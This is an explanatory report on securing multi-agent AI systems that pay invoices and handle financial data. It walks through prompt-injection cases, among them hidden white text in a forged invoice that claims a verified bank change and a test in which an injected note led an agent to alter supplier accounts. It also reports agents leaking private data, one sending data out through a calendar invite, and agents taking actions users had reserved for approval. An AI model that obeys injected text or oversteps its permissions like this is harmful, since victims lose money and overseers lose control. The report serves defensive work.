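# Security controls for multi-agent AI systems that handle sensitive financial data

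## What these systems do and how they can cause harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. On its own, the model can only read and write text. A tool is a function that reads data or changes something outside the agent, such as one that searches a mailbox, looks up an account or sends a payment order to a bank. The program runs in a loop. It gives the model the goal and all the text gathered so far, and the model names a tool to call. The program calls the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished the job. A multi-agent system is several agents that each do part of a task and pass messages, data or authority to one another. Usually one of them, the planning agent, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others.

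Banks, brokers and company finance departments have begun to let these systems read confidential records and, less often, move money. If an agent with a payment tool misreads an invoice, it makes a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer that somebody may or may not act on. Builders of these systems therefore have to decide what each agent may read and do, how much damage the agents could cause together before a person notices, and what should happen when a safeguard fails.

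### What financial firms use agents for

Much of the work so far is clerical or investigative. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity*, citing Reuters, mentions a partnership between Goldman Sachs and the AI company Anthropic to develop agents for transaction accounting and client vetting. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, includes a case study of a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and, according to the case study, helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in six months, though the study does not specify how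 much of that reduction was due to the agent.

Firms are more cautious about using AI in trading than in other work. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. In November, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

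The most detailed count of agents comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common use was supporting decisions, at 80% of firms, while 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve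 customer outcomes.

Other surveys give different figures, partly because they count pilots. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, 52% of industry respondents were adopting agents, with 29% still piloting and 23% further along. The share was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. Among the US banks in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), which ran from 28 April to 25 May, 51% were piloting agents and 39% were either scaling them across several functions or orchestrating several agents across workflows. The share of those banks with a full multi-agent system is therefore below 39%. These figures are all self-reported, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating adoption claims cautiously because "agentic" has no clear definition.

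### One invoice through four agents

Paying suppliers is a useful case to study because it is routine and frequent, involves confidential data at every step, and is already handled by existing products. In July 2026, Payouts.com launched a suite of agents that extract data from invoices, match the invoices against purchase orders, execute payouts and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*). In October, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced what they called the first live pilot of agents that initiate and complete invoice payments from end to end through suppliers' portals. These invoices had already been approved, so the decision to pay was made before the agents acted (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*).

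A large company might use four agents to pay 4,000 invoices a day. An intake agent reads invoices and emails. A records agent reads supplier and account data. A planning agent proposes payments, and a payment agent submits them to the bank.

A supplier emails a PDF invoice for £18,400. The planning agent assigns it to the intake agent, which opens the file, copies out the supplier's name, invoice number, purchase order number, amount, due date and bank account, and sends them back in a short message. The planning agent then asks the records agent to check these details against the company's records. The records agent looks up the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery note, the bank account on file for the supplier and the balance of the company account that will fund the payment, and reports that everything matches. Based on these two messages, the planning agent proposes paying £18,400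 to the account on the invoice on the due date. The payment agent turns the proposal into a payment order, submits it through the bank's interface and stores the confirmation number.

Both data and authority have changed hands several times here. The company lets the planning agent decide on payments, and the planning agent lets the payment agent make this one. Permission that a person or agent passes to another agent to act on its behalf is called delegated authority. The payment agent moves the money without seeing the invoice, relying on a proposal based on another agent's reading of the invoice, which an outsider wrote.

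Over an eight-hour day, 4,000 payments come to about one every seven seconds. At two minutes each, they would take 133 hours to process by hand, which is a day's work for about seventeen clerks. A company would build the system to save that labor, so having a person check every payment is a poor answer to the security problem.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, defines four levels of how much human checking remains. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2 it executes a broad range of transactions within policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3 people set only the high-level goals and constraints. The invoice system could run at level 1 or level 2 with the same four agents and models, but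 with different controls around them.

### What needs protecting, and why finance is a hard setting

Sensitive financial data includes customer account records, payment credentials and unpublished information that could move a market. The invoice system handles all three. Its records agent can read the names, account numbers and payment histories of everyone the company pays, including customers who are owed refunds. Its payment agent uses a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it order a payment. Market-moving information is easier to overlook because it can arrive in an ordinary invoice. If a law firm bills for due diligence on an unannounced takeover, for example, the intake agent then holds information that an outsider could use to make a lot of money on the stock market. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 74% of the financial firms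 rated data privacy and protection as a top risk of AI, more than chose any other risk.

Leaks do harm in any industry, but finance has the added problem that many payments are final. An instant transfer reaches the payee within seconds, and once the payee has moved the money elsewhere, the sender's bank can ask for it back but often cannot recover it. Mao and colleagues list irreversible transactions first among the properties of finance that general research on language-model security tends to ignore. They write mainly about blockchains and payments between programs over the internet, where there is often no intermediary bank to reverse a payment. Their point is somewhat weaker for a supplier payment that somebody queries the same afternoon, but it still holds for a fraud discovered at the end of the month.

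The attacker's reward is also unusually direct. An attacker who gets an agent to change the fourteen digits of a British supplier's sort code and account number receives the victim's payment on the due date, without having to find a buyer as a thief of medical records would.

### How harm comes about

Bad payments look much alike in the ledger, but they can have different causes. An outsider may manipulate an agent, an agent may make a mistake on its own, or a component may fail.

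Manipulating an agent usually means prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. This works because the agent's loop gives the model both the company's instructions and the supplier's PDF as text, and nothing in the model's construction guarantees that it will follow only the company's instructions. In the invoice system, a criminal might send a copy of the cardboard supplier's invoice with an extra line in white type on the white page. The line states that the supplier has changed banks, that the company has already verified the new account by phone, and that the intake agent should report it as verified. The intake agent copies the new account number into its message and adds the word "verified". The planning agent then chooses that account over the one on file. Criminals have sent forged changes of bank details to human clerks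 for years, but a clerk would not have seen the white text.

Attackers can target records as well as money. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a European Financial Services Round Table paper by security specialists at European banks and insurers, gives the example of an invoice attachment with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. In another example, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent that has a refund tool into sending a large sum to an outside account. Both attacks are plausible, but the paper presents them as illustrations from its workshops, not as incidents at named firms.

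Agents can make harmful errors without any attacker. For example, the cardboard supplier might send a reminder with the same invoice attached, this time as a blurry scan. If the intake agent misreads one digit of the invoice number, it finds no earlier invoice with that number and passes it on as new, and the company pays £18,400 twice. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms put hallucinations (plausible but false output) and unreliable results among the top risks. Errors can also come from how agents interact. 凤凰网 mentions a study from the Wharton business school that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, just by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. This was a simulation, and so few firms let agents trade that there is little live evidence either way, but it is a reason to doubt that testing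 each agent separately is enough.

Ordinary software failures can also cause harm. For example, the records agent queries the supplier database for mismatches between the invoice and the file. The database is overloaded and the request times out, but a badly written tool returns an empty list instead of an error. The planning agent treats the empty list as "no mismatches" and proposes the payment. Every model has responded reasonably to the text it received, but the company pays 500 unchecked invoices an hour until the outage ends.

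Many of the components that could fail come from outside the firm. In the UK survey, third-party implementations made up 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect several firms on the same day. The European Financial Services Round Table describes a smaller-scale case in which a flaw in an open-source memory library lets one customer's session read another's.

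These causes can combine. A criminal who learns that the company pays whenever the supplier lookup fails has a reason to make it fail, so it seems unwise to design defences only against attackers and leave breakdowns to the operations team.

### The controls and the principles behind them

Access restrictions determine which data each agent can read and which tools it can call. If the intake agent has no payment tool, the white text in the PDF cannot make it pay anyone, but could still make it send a false message to an agent further along. Execution limits cap the amount, rate, number of steps, cost or duration of what agents do. A cap on payments to any recently changed bank account would limit the loss from the forged invoice, and would do the same if the intake agent had simply misread the account number. Failure behaviour is what the system does when any part of it, including a control,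 stops working. A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the control that should check it is unavailable, and fails open if it lets the action through. The system with the overloaded database failed open, though probably nobody chose that behaviour. Failing closed also has a drawback, since suppliers go unpaid while the database is down.

Firms are more likely to have AI policies than to monitor or test their systems. In the UK survey, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. DIGIT reports that only around half did ongoing monitoring, and about the same share tested for leaks or reviewed their systems periodically.

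Most of the ideas behind these controls are old. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on keeping the users of a shared computer out of one another's data. Two of its eight design principles apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that each component gets only the access its present task needs. This limits the damage a component can do when it goes wrong, though it doesn't prevent the failure, so it suits a part as unpredictable as a language model. Fail-safe defaults means that the system starts with no access and grants only what someone has explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because somebody soon complains when a missing permission blocks something legitimate, while a missing prohibition allows something it should not and may go unnoticed.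 For the payment agent, this means using a list of approved payees rather than a list of blocked ones. Failing closed applies the same reasoning to missing controls, so the system refuses an action when a control it depends on is unavailable.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military security policy mostly tries to prevent disclosure, while a company cares at least as much about preventing anyone from falsifying its books. They described two main commercial defences against fraud and error. The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change the accounts only through vetted programs that keep them consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The second is separation of duties, the rule that no single person or agent can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In their example of a purchase,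 different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who invents an invoice then cannot easily get it paid, because there is no order or delivery to match it.

Dividing invoice processing among four agents is much like dividing it among four clerks, but it may not create four separate duties. Clark and Wilson knew that separation of duties fails when employees collude, and agents can produce the same effect without conspiring. If the planning agent accepts the word "verified" from the intake agent, and the payment agent accepts whatever the planning agent proposes, one forged PDF is enough to get a payment through every stage. If all four agents run on the same model, they may also share its blind spots. A single agent with every permission is worse still. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval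 Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a company that gives one AI access to email, procurement, accounting systems and payments can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". Splitting the work among agents restores the separation only if at least one of them, or a piece of ordinary code, checks the payment against something that whoever wrote the invoice could not have written.

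## Mapping the data and ranking the actions

Before a company can check a payment against something the invoice's author could not have written, it has to know where text from the invoice can go. It needs an inventory that lists every data source, tool, shared memory and message channel in the system, and maps which data can reach each agent and exit. An exit is any point where data or money can leave the company's control.

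*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) says that many institutions struggle to identify which agents they have in production, what those agents may do and what contains them. The working draft, whose lead author is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, proposes a record for each deployed system that names the model and version, the tools, the credentials, the accountable owner and the date. For a multi-agent system, the record also covers how the agents connect, who may delegate what to whom, and how credentials pass between them.

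### The inventory for the invoice system

The list should come from the running configuration, because design documents go out of date. Suppose the design of the invoice system describes the records agent as read-only, but whoever set it up gave it a copy of a clerk's login, which can also edit the supplier file. Hsu and colleagues use almost the same case, a read-only policy with a credential that can write, as an example of a conflict the record should show. Suppose also that the four agents share a store of notes on each invoice, and that the planning agent writes the notes and all four agents read them.

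| Item | What it holds | Who writes to it | Who reads it | Exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | Invoices and emails, some confidential | Anyone who knows the address | Intake agent | No, if the login cannot send |
| Supplier file | Names, bank accounts, payment histories | Finance staff; records agent, through its login | Records agent | No |
| Purchase orders and delivery notes | What the company ordered and received | Purchasing and warehouse staff | Records agent | No |
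| Account balance | Funds available | The bank | Records agent | No |
| Messages between agents | Invoice details, results of checks, proposals | All four agents | The agent addressed | No |
| Shared notes | A summary of each invoice and its checks | Planning agent | All four agents | No |
| Payment tool | Payment orders and the bank credential | Payment agent | The bank | Yes |
| Tool-call log | Every request to a tool and every result | The agent software | Engineers and the log-hosting firm | Yes |
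| Model service | All the text each agent has gathered | All four agents | The model provider | Yes |

The payment tool is the obvious place where data leaves the system. The model service is easier to overlook because it looks like part of the agent. But if an outside provider runs the model, everything an agent reads goes to that provider at every step.

The next step is to add arrows that show where the data goes. The account number on the cardboard supplier's invoice travels from the mailbox to the intake agent, the planning agent, the payment agent and the bank. The law firm's invoice for the secret takeover starts on the same route, but the planning agent also saves a summary in the shared notes. All four agents can now read the summary, and the software copies it into a log that another company hosts. Someone who reviewed the mailbox, the notes and the log separately might approve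 all three. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes the same gap in existing tests. A system can pass separate tests of its database and its memory and still leak a value that goes from the database to memory and then to another agent.

The company should note beside each arrow which fields the receiver needs. For example, the planning agent needs to know whether the bank details match, but not the supplier's payment history. These notes later become the agents' permissions and the labels that software can use to enforce the map.

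### How much passes between agents

Messages between agents belong in the inventory because they seem to carry more unnecessary data than anything else the system produces. The main evidence is *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a store of private fields (a median of 29) and a list of the fields the task requires (usually three). A leak occurs when a private field outside that list appears in a channel.

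The benchmark can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. The full-scale measurements cover only final outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Mistral Large) and kept 4,979 records. Each record contains one run by a single agent and one by a pair of agents, in which a coordinator delegates to a worker.

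In the two-agent runs, private data leaked through messages between the agents 68.8% of the time, through shared memory 46.7% and through final outputs 27.2%. Single agents leaked private data in 43.2% of their final outputs, so splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output but spread more private data through internal channels. Messages leaked more often than outputs for every model, but the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of messages and 3.3% of outputs, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large.

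In 2,076 runs, or 41.7% of the total, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory had leaked data. Since 68.9% of all runs leaked somewhere, an auditor who read only the outputs would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs. The paper gives the share of violations missed as 41.7% because it divides by all runs instead of leaking runs. In finance, the auditor would have missed roughly 69% of the leaking runs, because finance had the cleanest final outputs of the four domains.

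The benchmark defines "leak" strictly. If the records agent sends the planning agent a supplier's whole record, that counts as a leak even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish such oversharing from an actual breach. Oversharing still matters in the invoice system because the planning agent also reads text that outsiders wrote, and its messages go to the log and the model provider.

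The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a system built today, because all five models date from 2024 and the set-up had only two agents. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. Something about the set-up other than attacks must explain most of the gap between the two tests. The paper attributes it to the attacks in the main test, but messages there leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs under the strongest attacks.

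Newer work suggests the problem persists and depends heavily on the set-up. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested agents on 936 tasks and found relatively low leakage with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, and often much higher leakage with Gemini 3.x, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, although these three also completed most of their tasks. The same model leaked at different rates in different frameworks, and repeated runs exposed more leaks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. Agents that finished the job often read data they did not need or sent data to the wrong recipient.

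The number of agents also matters, which is a reason to list recipients as well as channels. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios in three kinds of arrangement: a coordinator with workers, agents that talk as equals, and a hierarchy. The overall rate at which protected values surfaced stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The rate of disclosure to added agents was 0% by definition in the two-agent baseline, which had none, but it reached as much as 52.2% in the larger arrangements, a high rate for agents not authorized to see the data. They also point out that the recipient is identified only for messages and reads from shared memory, so the person drawing the map has to find out who receives data through logs, files and tool calls.

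Long conversations can increase leakage. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found that in two-agent dialogues, one small model leaked about three times as much over six turns as over one, while another model's leakage did not increase. A link that lets two agents talk freely therefore deserves a closer look than one that carries a single reply.

### The Rule of Two, applied to the whole chain

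The map also shows where an attacker's text could meet confidential data and the power to do something with it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
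- It can change something or communicate externally.

An attacker needs all three to steal or misuse private data through an injected instruction, so removing any one breaks the attack. If a task requires all three, Meta advises that the agent should not work autonomously and that a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. Meta also warns that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes. For example, it would not stop the company from paying £18,400 twice because of the blurry scan.

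Each agent in the invoice system passes. The intake agent reads untrusted and confidential mail but cannot change or send anything. The records agent can read private data and, because of the copied login, edit it, but it never opens an email. The planning agent only reads and writes the shared notes and sends messages. The payment agent has the bank credential and can pay, but it never sees an invoice.

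The messages between agents undo all this, because the intake agent passes the supplier's text to the planning agent, which passes the details to the records agent for checking and to the payment agent for payment. A line of white text in a PDF can therefore influence an agent that can edit suppliers' bank accounts and another that can send money. A strict reading of Meta's rule would count a message based on an outsider's text as untrusted input, but a reviewer who looks only at each agent's tools would miss this input.

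Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, turned this into a check that a computer can run before the system starts:

1. Label the tools: U for those that bring in text an outsider could have written, P for those that show confidential data, and C for those that can alter records or send anything out. Give each agent the labels of its tools.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, either directly or by writing to something that the second reads.
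3. Follow the arrows from every agent labelled U. The agents they reach, including the starting ones, form the set R(U). Do the same for P to get R(P).
4. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both R(U) and R(P) has the label C.

For the invoice system, the check flags the records agent and the payment agent, and also the planning agent if writing notes counts as a change. Revoking the records agent's editing rights would remove the most dangerous path. The payment agent would still be flagged because its job is to make payments.

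Alhindi tested the idea on a five-agent accounts-payable team running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent kept the rule, but the team as a whole broke it. The test email contained a genuine invoice, a new bank account, and a note telling any AI assistant that the owner had confirmed the account by phone. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent, which never read email itself. In 7 runs, that agent changed the supplier's account in the bank's list of payees, and in one of those it also replaced two other suppliers' accounts. No money went to the attacker during the test because the team had approved the invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted four fields, and neither the note nor the account change got through in another 40 runs.

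This test used one team, one email and one fairly weak model, so 7 in 40 is not an estimate of the risk elsewhere. The path is the more useful finding, and the check had found it before any model ran. The check was reliable because its graph came from the same configuration that the operating system used to enforce permissions. A graph that a company draws from its documentation can omit a real path.

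### Ranking the actions

Meta recommends human approval for an agent with all three properties, but nobody can carefully approve 4,000 payments a day. The company has to decide which actions matter most, and ranking them by amount or reversibility can mislead. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, so it ranks at the bottom by amount. It also looks easy to undo. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. A change to the supplier file would arguably fall into the fifth class, internal writes, which they call reversible, while moving funds is in the ninth.

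*AURA-Eval* (2026) adds ratings for the amount, how many people or records an action affects, whether anyone can stop it in time, and how much else depends on what it changes. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, uses the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, along with the agent's autonomy. Autonomy is better left out of a ranking used to decide how much autonomy each action should get.

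A workable method starts with reversibility. An action begins in tier 1 if it changes nothing, tier 2 if the company can undo it alone, tier 3 if undoing it needs an outsider's cooperation, and tier 4 if nobody can undo it. It then moves up one tier, to a maximum of 4, for each of these that applies:

- More than £50,000 is at stake, including the cost of dealing with a leak.
- It affects more than 100 people or firms.
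- Someone would probably notice a mistake only after the chance to undo it had passed. This does not apply to reading, which leaves nothing to undo.

The thresholds are illustrative, and each company would set its own.

| Action | Starting tier | Reasons to move it up | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one supplier's record | 1 | None | 1 |
| Save a payment proposal | 2 | None | 2 |
| Export the file on all 3,000 suppliers | 1 | Cost of a leak; number affected | 3 |
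| Pay £18,400 to an account the company has paid before | 3 | None | 3 |
| Pay £18,400 to a new account | 3 | Late detection | 4 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | Amount; late detection | 4 |

The bank details are in tier 4 because every later payment depends on them. If the cardboard supplier sends one £18,400 invoice a week and takes six weeks to complain that nobody has paid, the company has lost £110,400. Restoring the old account number at that point is easy, but it doesn't recover the money. By contrast, a known supplier can credit a mistaken payment against the next invoice, even if nobody notices the mistake until the end of the month.

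Each request has its own tier, because the same tool can perform actions with different risks. Reading one record and exporting 3,000 may use the same database tool, and a payment of £60,000 to a known account would move from tier 3 to tier 4. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also assigns its four risk tiers by request for this reason, but as research annotations rather than a security standard.

An action's tier also depends on what other agents do with its result. Hsu and colleagues note that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could carry out alone, as when one retrieves data, another builds a transaction and another submits it. Saving a proposal is a tier 2 action only if something can still stop the proposal from being carried out. If the payment agent pays whatever the planning agent proposes, proposing a payment has the same effect as making one and should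 have the same tier.

The tiers can then determine which actions need approval and from whom. Approval may not be enough for the most harmful actions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear, detecting it afterwards is no use, so the agent should not have permission to take the action, or the action should go through a separate process without agents.

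### How a poor inventory shows itself

An incomplete list undermines both the chain check and the tiers, and a common gap is a tool that nobody listed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's measured attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent sent the information to the attacker's address in a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked for an email, so it scored the run as a success for the defence. The equivalent in the invoice system would be a mailbox login that can also send email, which would give the intake agent all three of Meta's properties by itself.

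The map is also missing a memory store if an agent mentions a supplier's old account number that is in neither the invoice nor the supplier file. Logs are probably the most common gap, because the software writes them automatically. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) has 146 tasks that test for leaks through such side routes. In some of them, the model correctly hides a password in its reply, but the software writes it unredacted into the tool-call log. In a smaller AgentLeak test, with 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and that logs leaked even more often.

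A company can look for these gaps by creating a fictitious supplier with a unique account number, running one invoice through the system, and searching every database, log and backup for the number a week later. If the number turns up anywhere that is not on the list, the list is incomplete. Finding no stray copies is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a search for an exact string would miss paraphrases, which made up 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected.

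Any change to the system puts the map out of date, so the search needs repeating. For Hsu and colleagues, grounds for voiding an earlier assessment include a more consequential type of action, a new delegation path, or a model update that could alter behaviour. In the invoice system, even giving the intake agent access to a calendar should prompt someone to recheck the table.

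## Giving each agent only the access it needs

The records agent in the invoice system can edit suppliers' bank details because someone gave it a copy of a clerk's login. The company could remove the editing right from that login, but then the clerk would lose it too. The database log also doesn't distinguish the clerk's changes from the agent's, because it records both under the same name. To restrict agents separately, the company has to give each one its own identity.

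### An identity and a short-lived credential

Companies often connect software through a shared service account, which has one password or key that seldom changes. If all four agents use the same account, each gets every permission that any of them needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that anyone who holds a fixed key can use it. The receiving system cannot tell a proper request from one that an attacker injected.

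The alternative is a lasting identity for each agent, with temporary credentials issued under it. When one agent works directly for one person, this takes six steps:

1. The company registers the agent and records its owner, model, tools and permitted data.
2. When the agent's program starts, the platform that runs it checks that it is the registered program and gives it proof of identity. This proof does not open any database.
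3. A payments manager signs in and starts the day's run, which creates a token for the manager.
4. The agent's program sends its proof of identity and the manager's token to an authorization server, a separate service that issues credentials, and requests permission to read one supplier's record.
5. The server checks the request against its rules and issues a new token. The token works only for that record, only at the supplier database, and only for, say, five minutes.
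6. The database checks the token, returns the record, and logs both the manager and the agent.

The ordinary code around the model should handle the tokens, because an injected instruction could get the model to reveal any token in its context. If a token leaks anyway, the thief can use it to access only one record, and only for five minutes. Revoking live credentials in an emergency needs a separate procedure.

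Steps 4 and 5 follow OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 extension of the standard that many websites use to let one service act for a user at another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the new token has separate fields for the user ("sub", for subject) and the agent ("act", for actor). The log would show only the manager if the agent reused the manager's token, or only the service account if the agent used one. When the planning agent passes work to the records agent, the exchange happens again, and the actor field can hold the whole nested chain of agents. The standard treats earlier agents in the chain as informational only, so a database should base its decision only on the user, the current agent and the token's permissions.

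No official guide yet describes how to put these pieces together for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes building on existing standards, including OAuth for delegation, SPIFFE for proving which program is running, and SCIM for creating and deleting identities. One of the paper's open questions is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration project, according to the summary of Galluzzo's November 2026 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

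### How authority should shrink at each hand-over

Let U be the set of things the user may do, R the set the agent's role allows, and T the set the task needs. The agent should get at most U ∩ R ∩ T, which contains only the permissions found in all three sets. A sub-agent should get a subset of that. For the cardboard supplier's £18,400 invoice, the sets might look like this:

| Permission | Manager (U) | Planning agent's role (R) | This invoice (T) | Planning agent gets | Records agent gets |
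|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier records | All 3,000 | All 3,000 | Cardboard supplier | Cardboard supplier | Cardboard supplier |
| Read orders and delivery notes | All | All | One order | One order | One order |
| Read account balances | Trading account | All accounts | Trading account | Trading account | Trading account |
| Propose payments | Up to £50,000 | Up to £50,000 | £18,400 | £18,400 | None |
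| Edit supplier records | All 3,000 | None | None | None | None |
| Order payments | Up to £50,000 | None | £18,400 | None | None |

An agent's task, its role and its manager's permissions each limit what it can access. If the task involves one of 3,000 suppliers, the task's limits stop an injected instruction from making the agent read the others' records. The role's limits stop the planning agent from ordering the payment, even though the manager could order it and the invoice calls for it. The manager's limits stop the agent from reading data the manager may not see, such as the payroll account balance, even if the task requires it.

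The planning agent has to hold the read permissions to pass them on, but it never needs to use them. The company can therefore give it a token that only the authorization server accepts, so the agent can't use the token to read the supplier database.

The planning agent can't give the payment agent authority to pay, because it has no permission to order payments itself. If the company added that permission, the agent that proposes payments could also authorize them. The payment agent's permission should come from the manager on a separate branch, using the payment agent's own role. That permission covers one payment of £18,400 to the account on file, and the server should grant it only after ordinary code has matched the proposal to the company's records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", rules about what a delegator may grant. Here, one such rule would forbid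 the planning agent from granting any right to pay.

Token exchange does not shrink permissions by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a program can request and receive a token with wider permissions than an agent earlier in the chain had. The company has to configure the authorization server to calculate the intersection. All its systems also need to share one list of permission names, or the server cannot tell whether one permission is narrower than another. *HDP* (2026) notes that every exchange also needs a server the agent can reach. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits that let an agent narrow a token offline. These formats suit loose networks of agents, but a company that runs all four agents itself can probably rely on a central server.

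*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a system that does this calculation outside the model and adds bans on combinations of actions. For example, an agent may read bank details or send email, but not both in one session. At each hand-over, the system keeps only the permissions that appear in both the delegator's set and the new agent's role, and keeps every ban that appears in either. In the main test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run to simulate a successful injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with injected instructions, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains, but the agents' scores for useful work also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

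Restrictions can also get lost between agents without an attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. One task was to validate supplier payments and prepare a batch without issuing any. A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks, compared with 2.7% with one level of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. The three-level setup also had more agents.

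Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. Checking every tool call against the user's original request reduced unauthorized actions for every model and lowered task completion by 1.6 points. Passing a shrinking set of permissions down the chain of agents blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. This is a serious objection to shrinking permissions at each hand-over, since a permission left out early can block a later step. A sensible response is to have ordinary code list the access needed for the whole invoice at the start, so that the list doesn't depend on how the planning agent words a subtask, and then to check each call against it.

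### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user with no access to the billing file named that file as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

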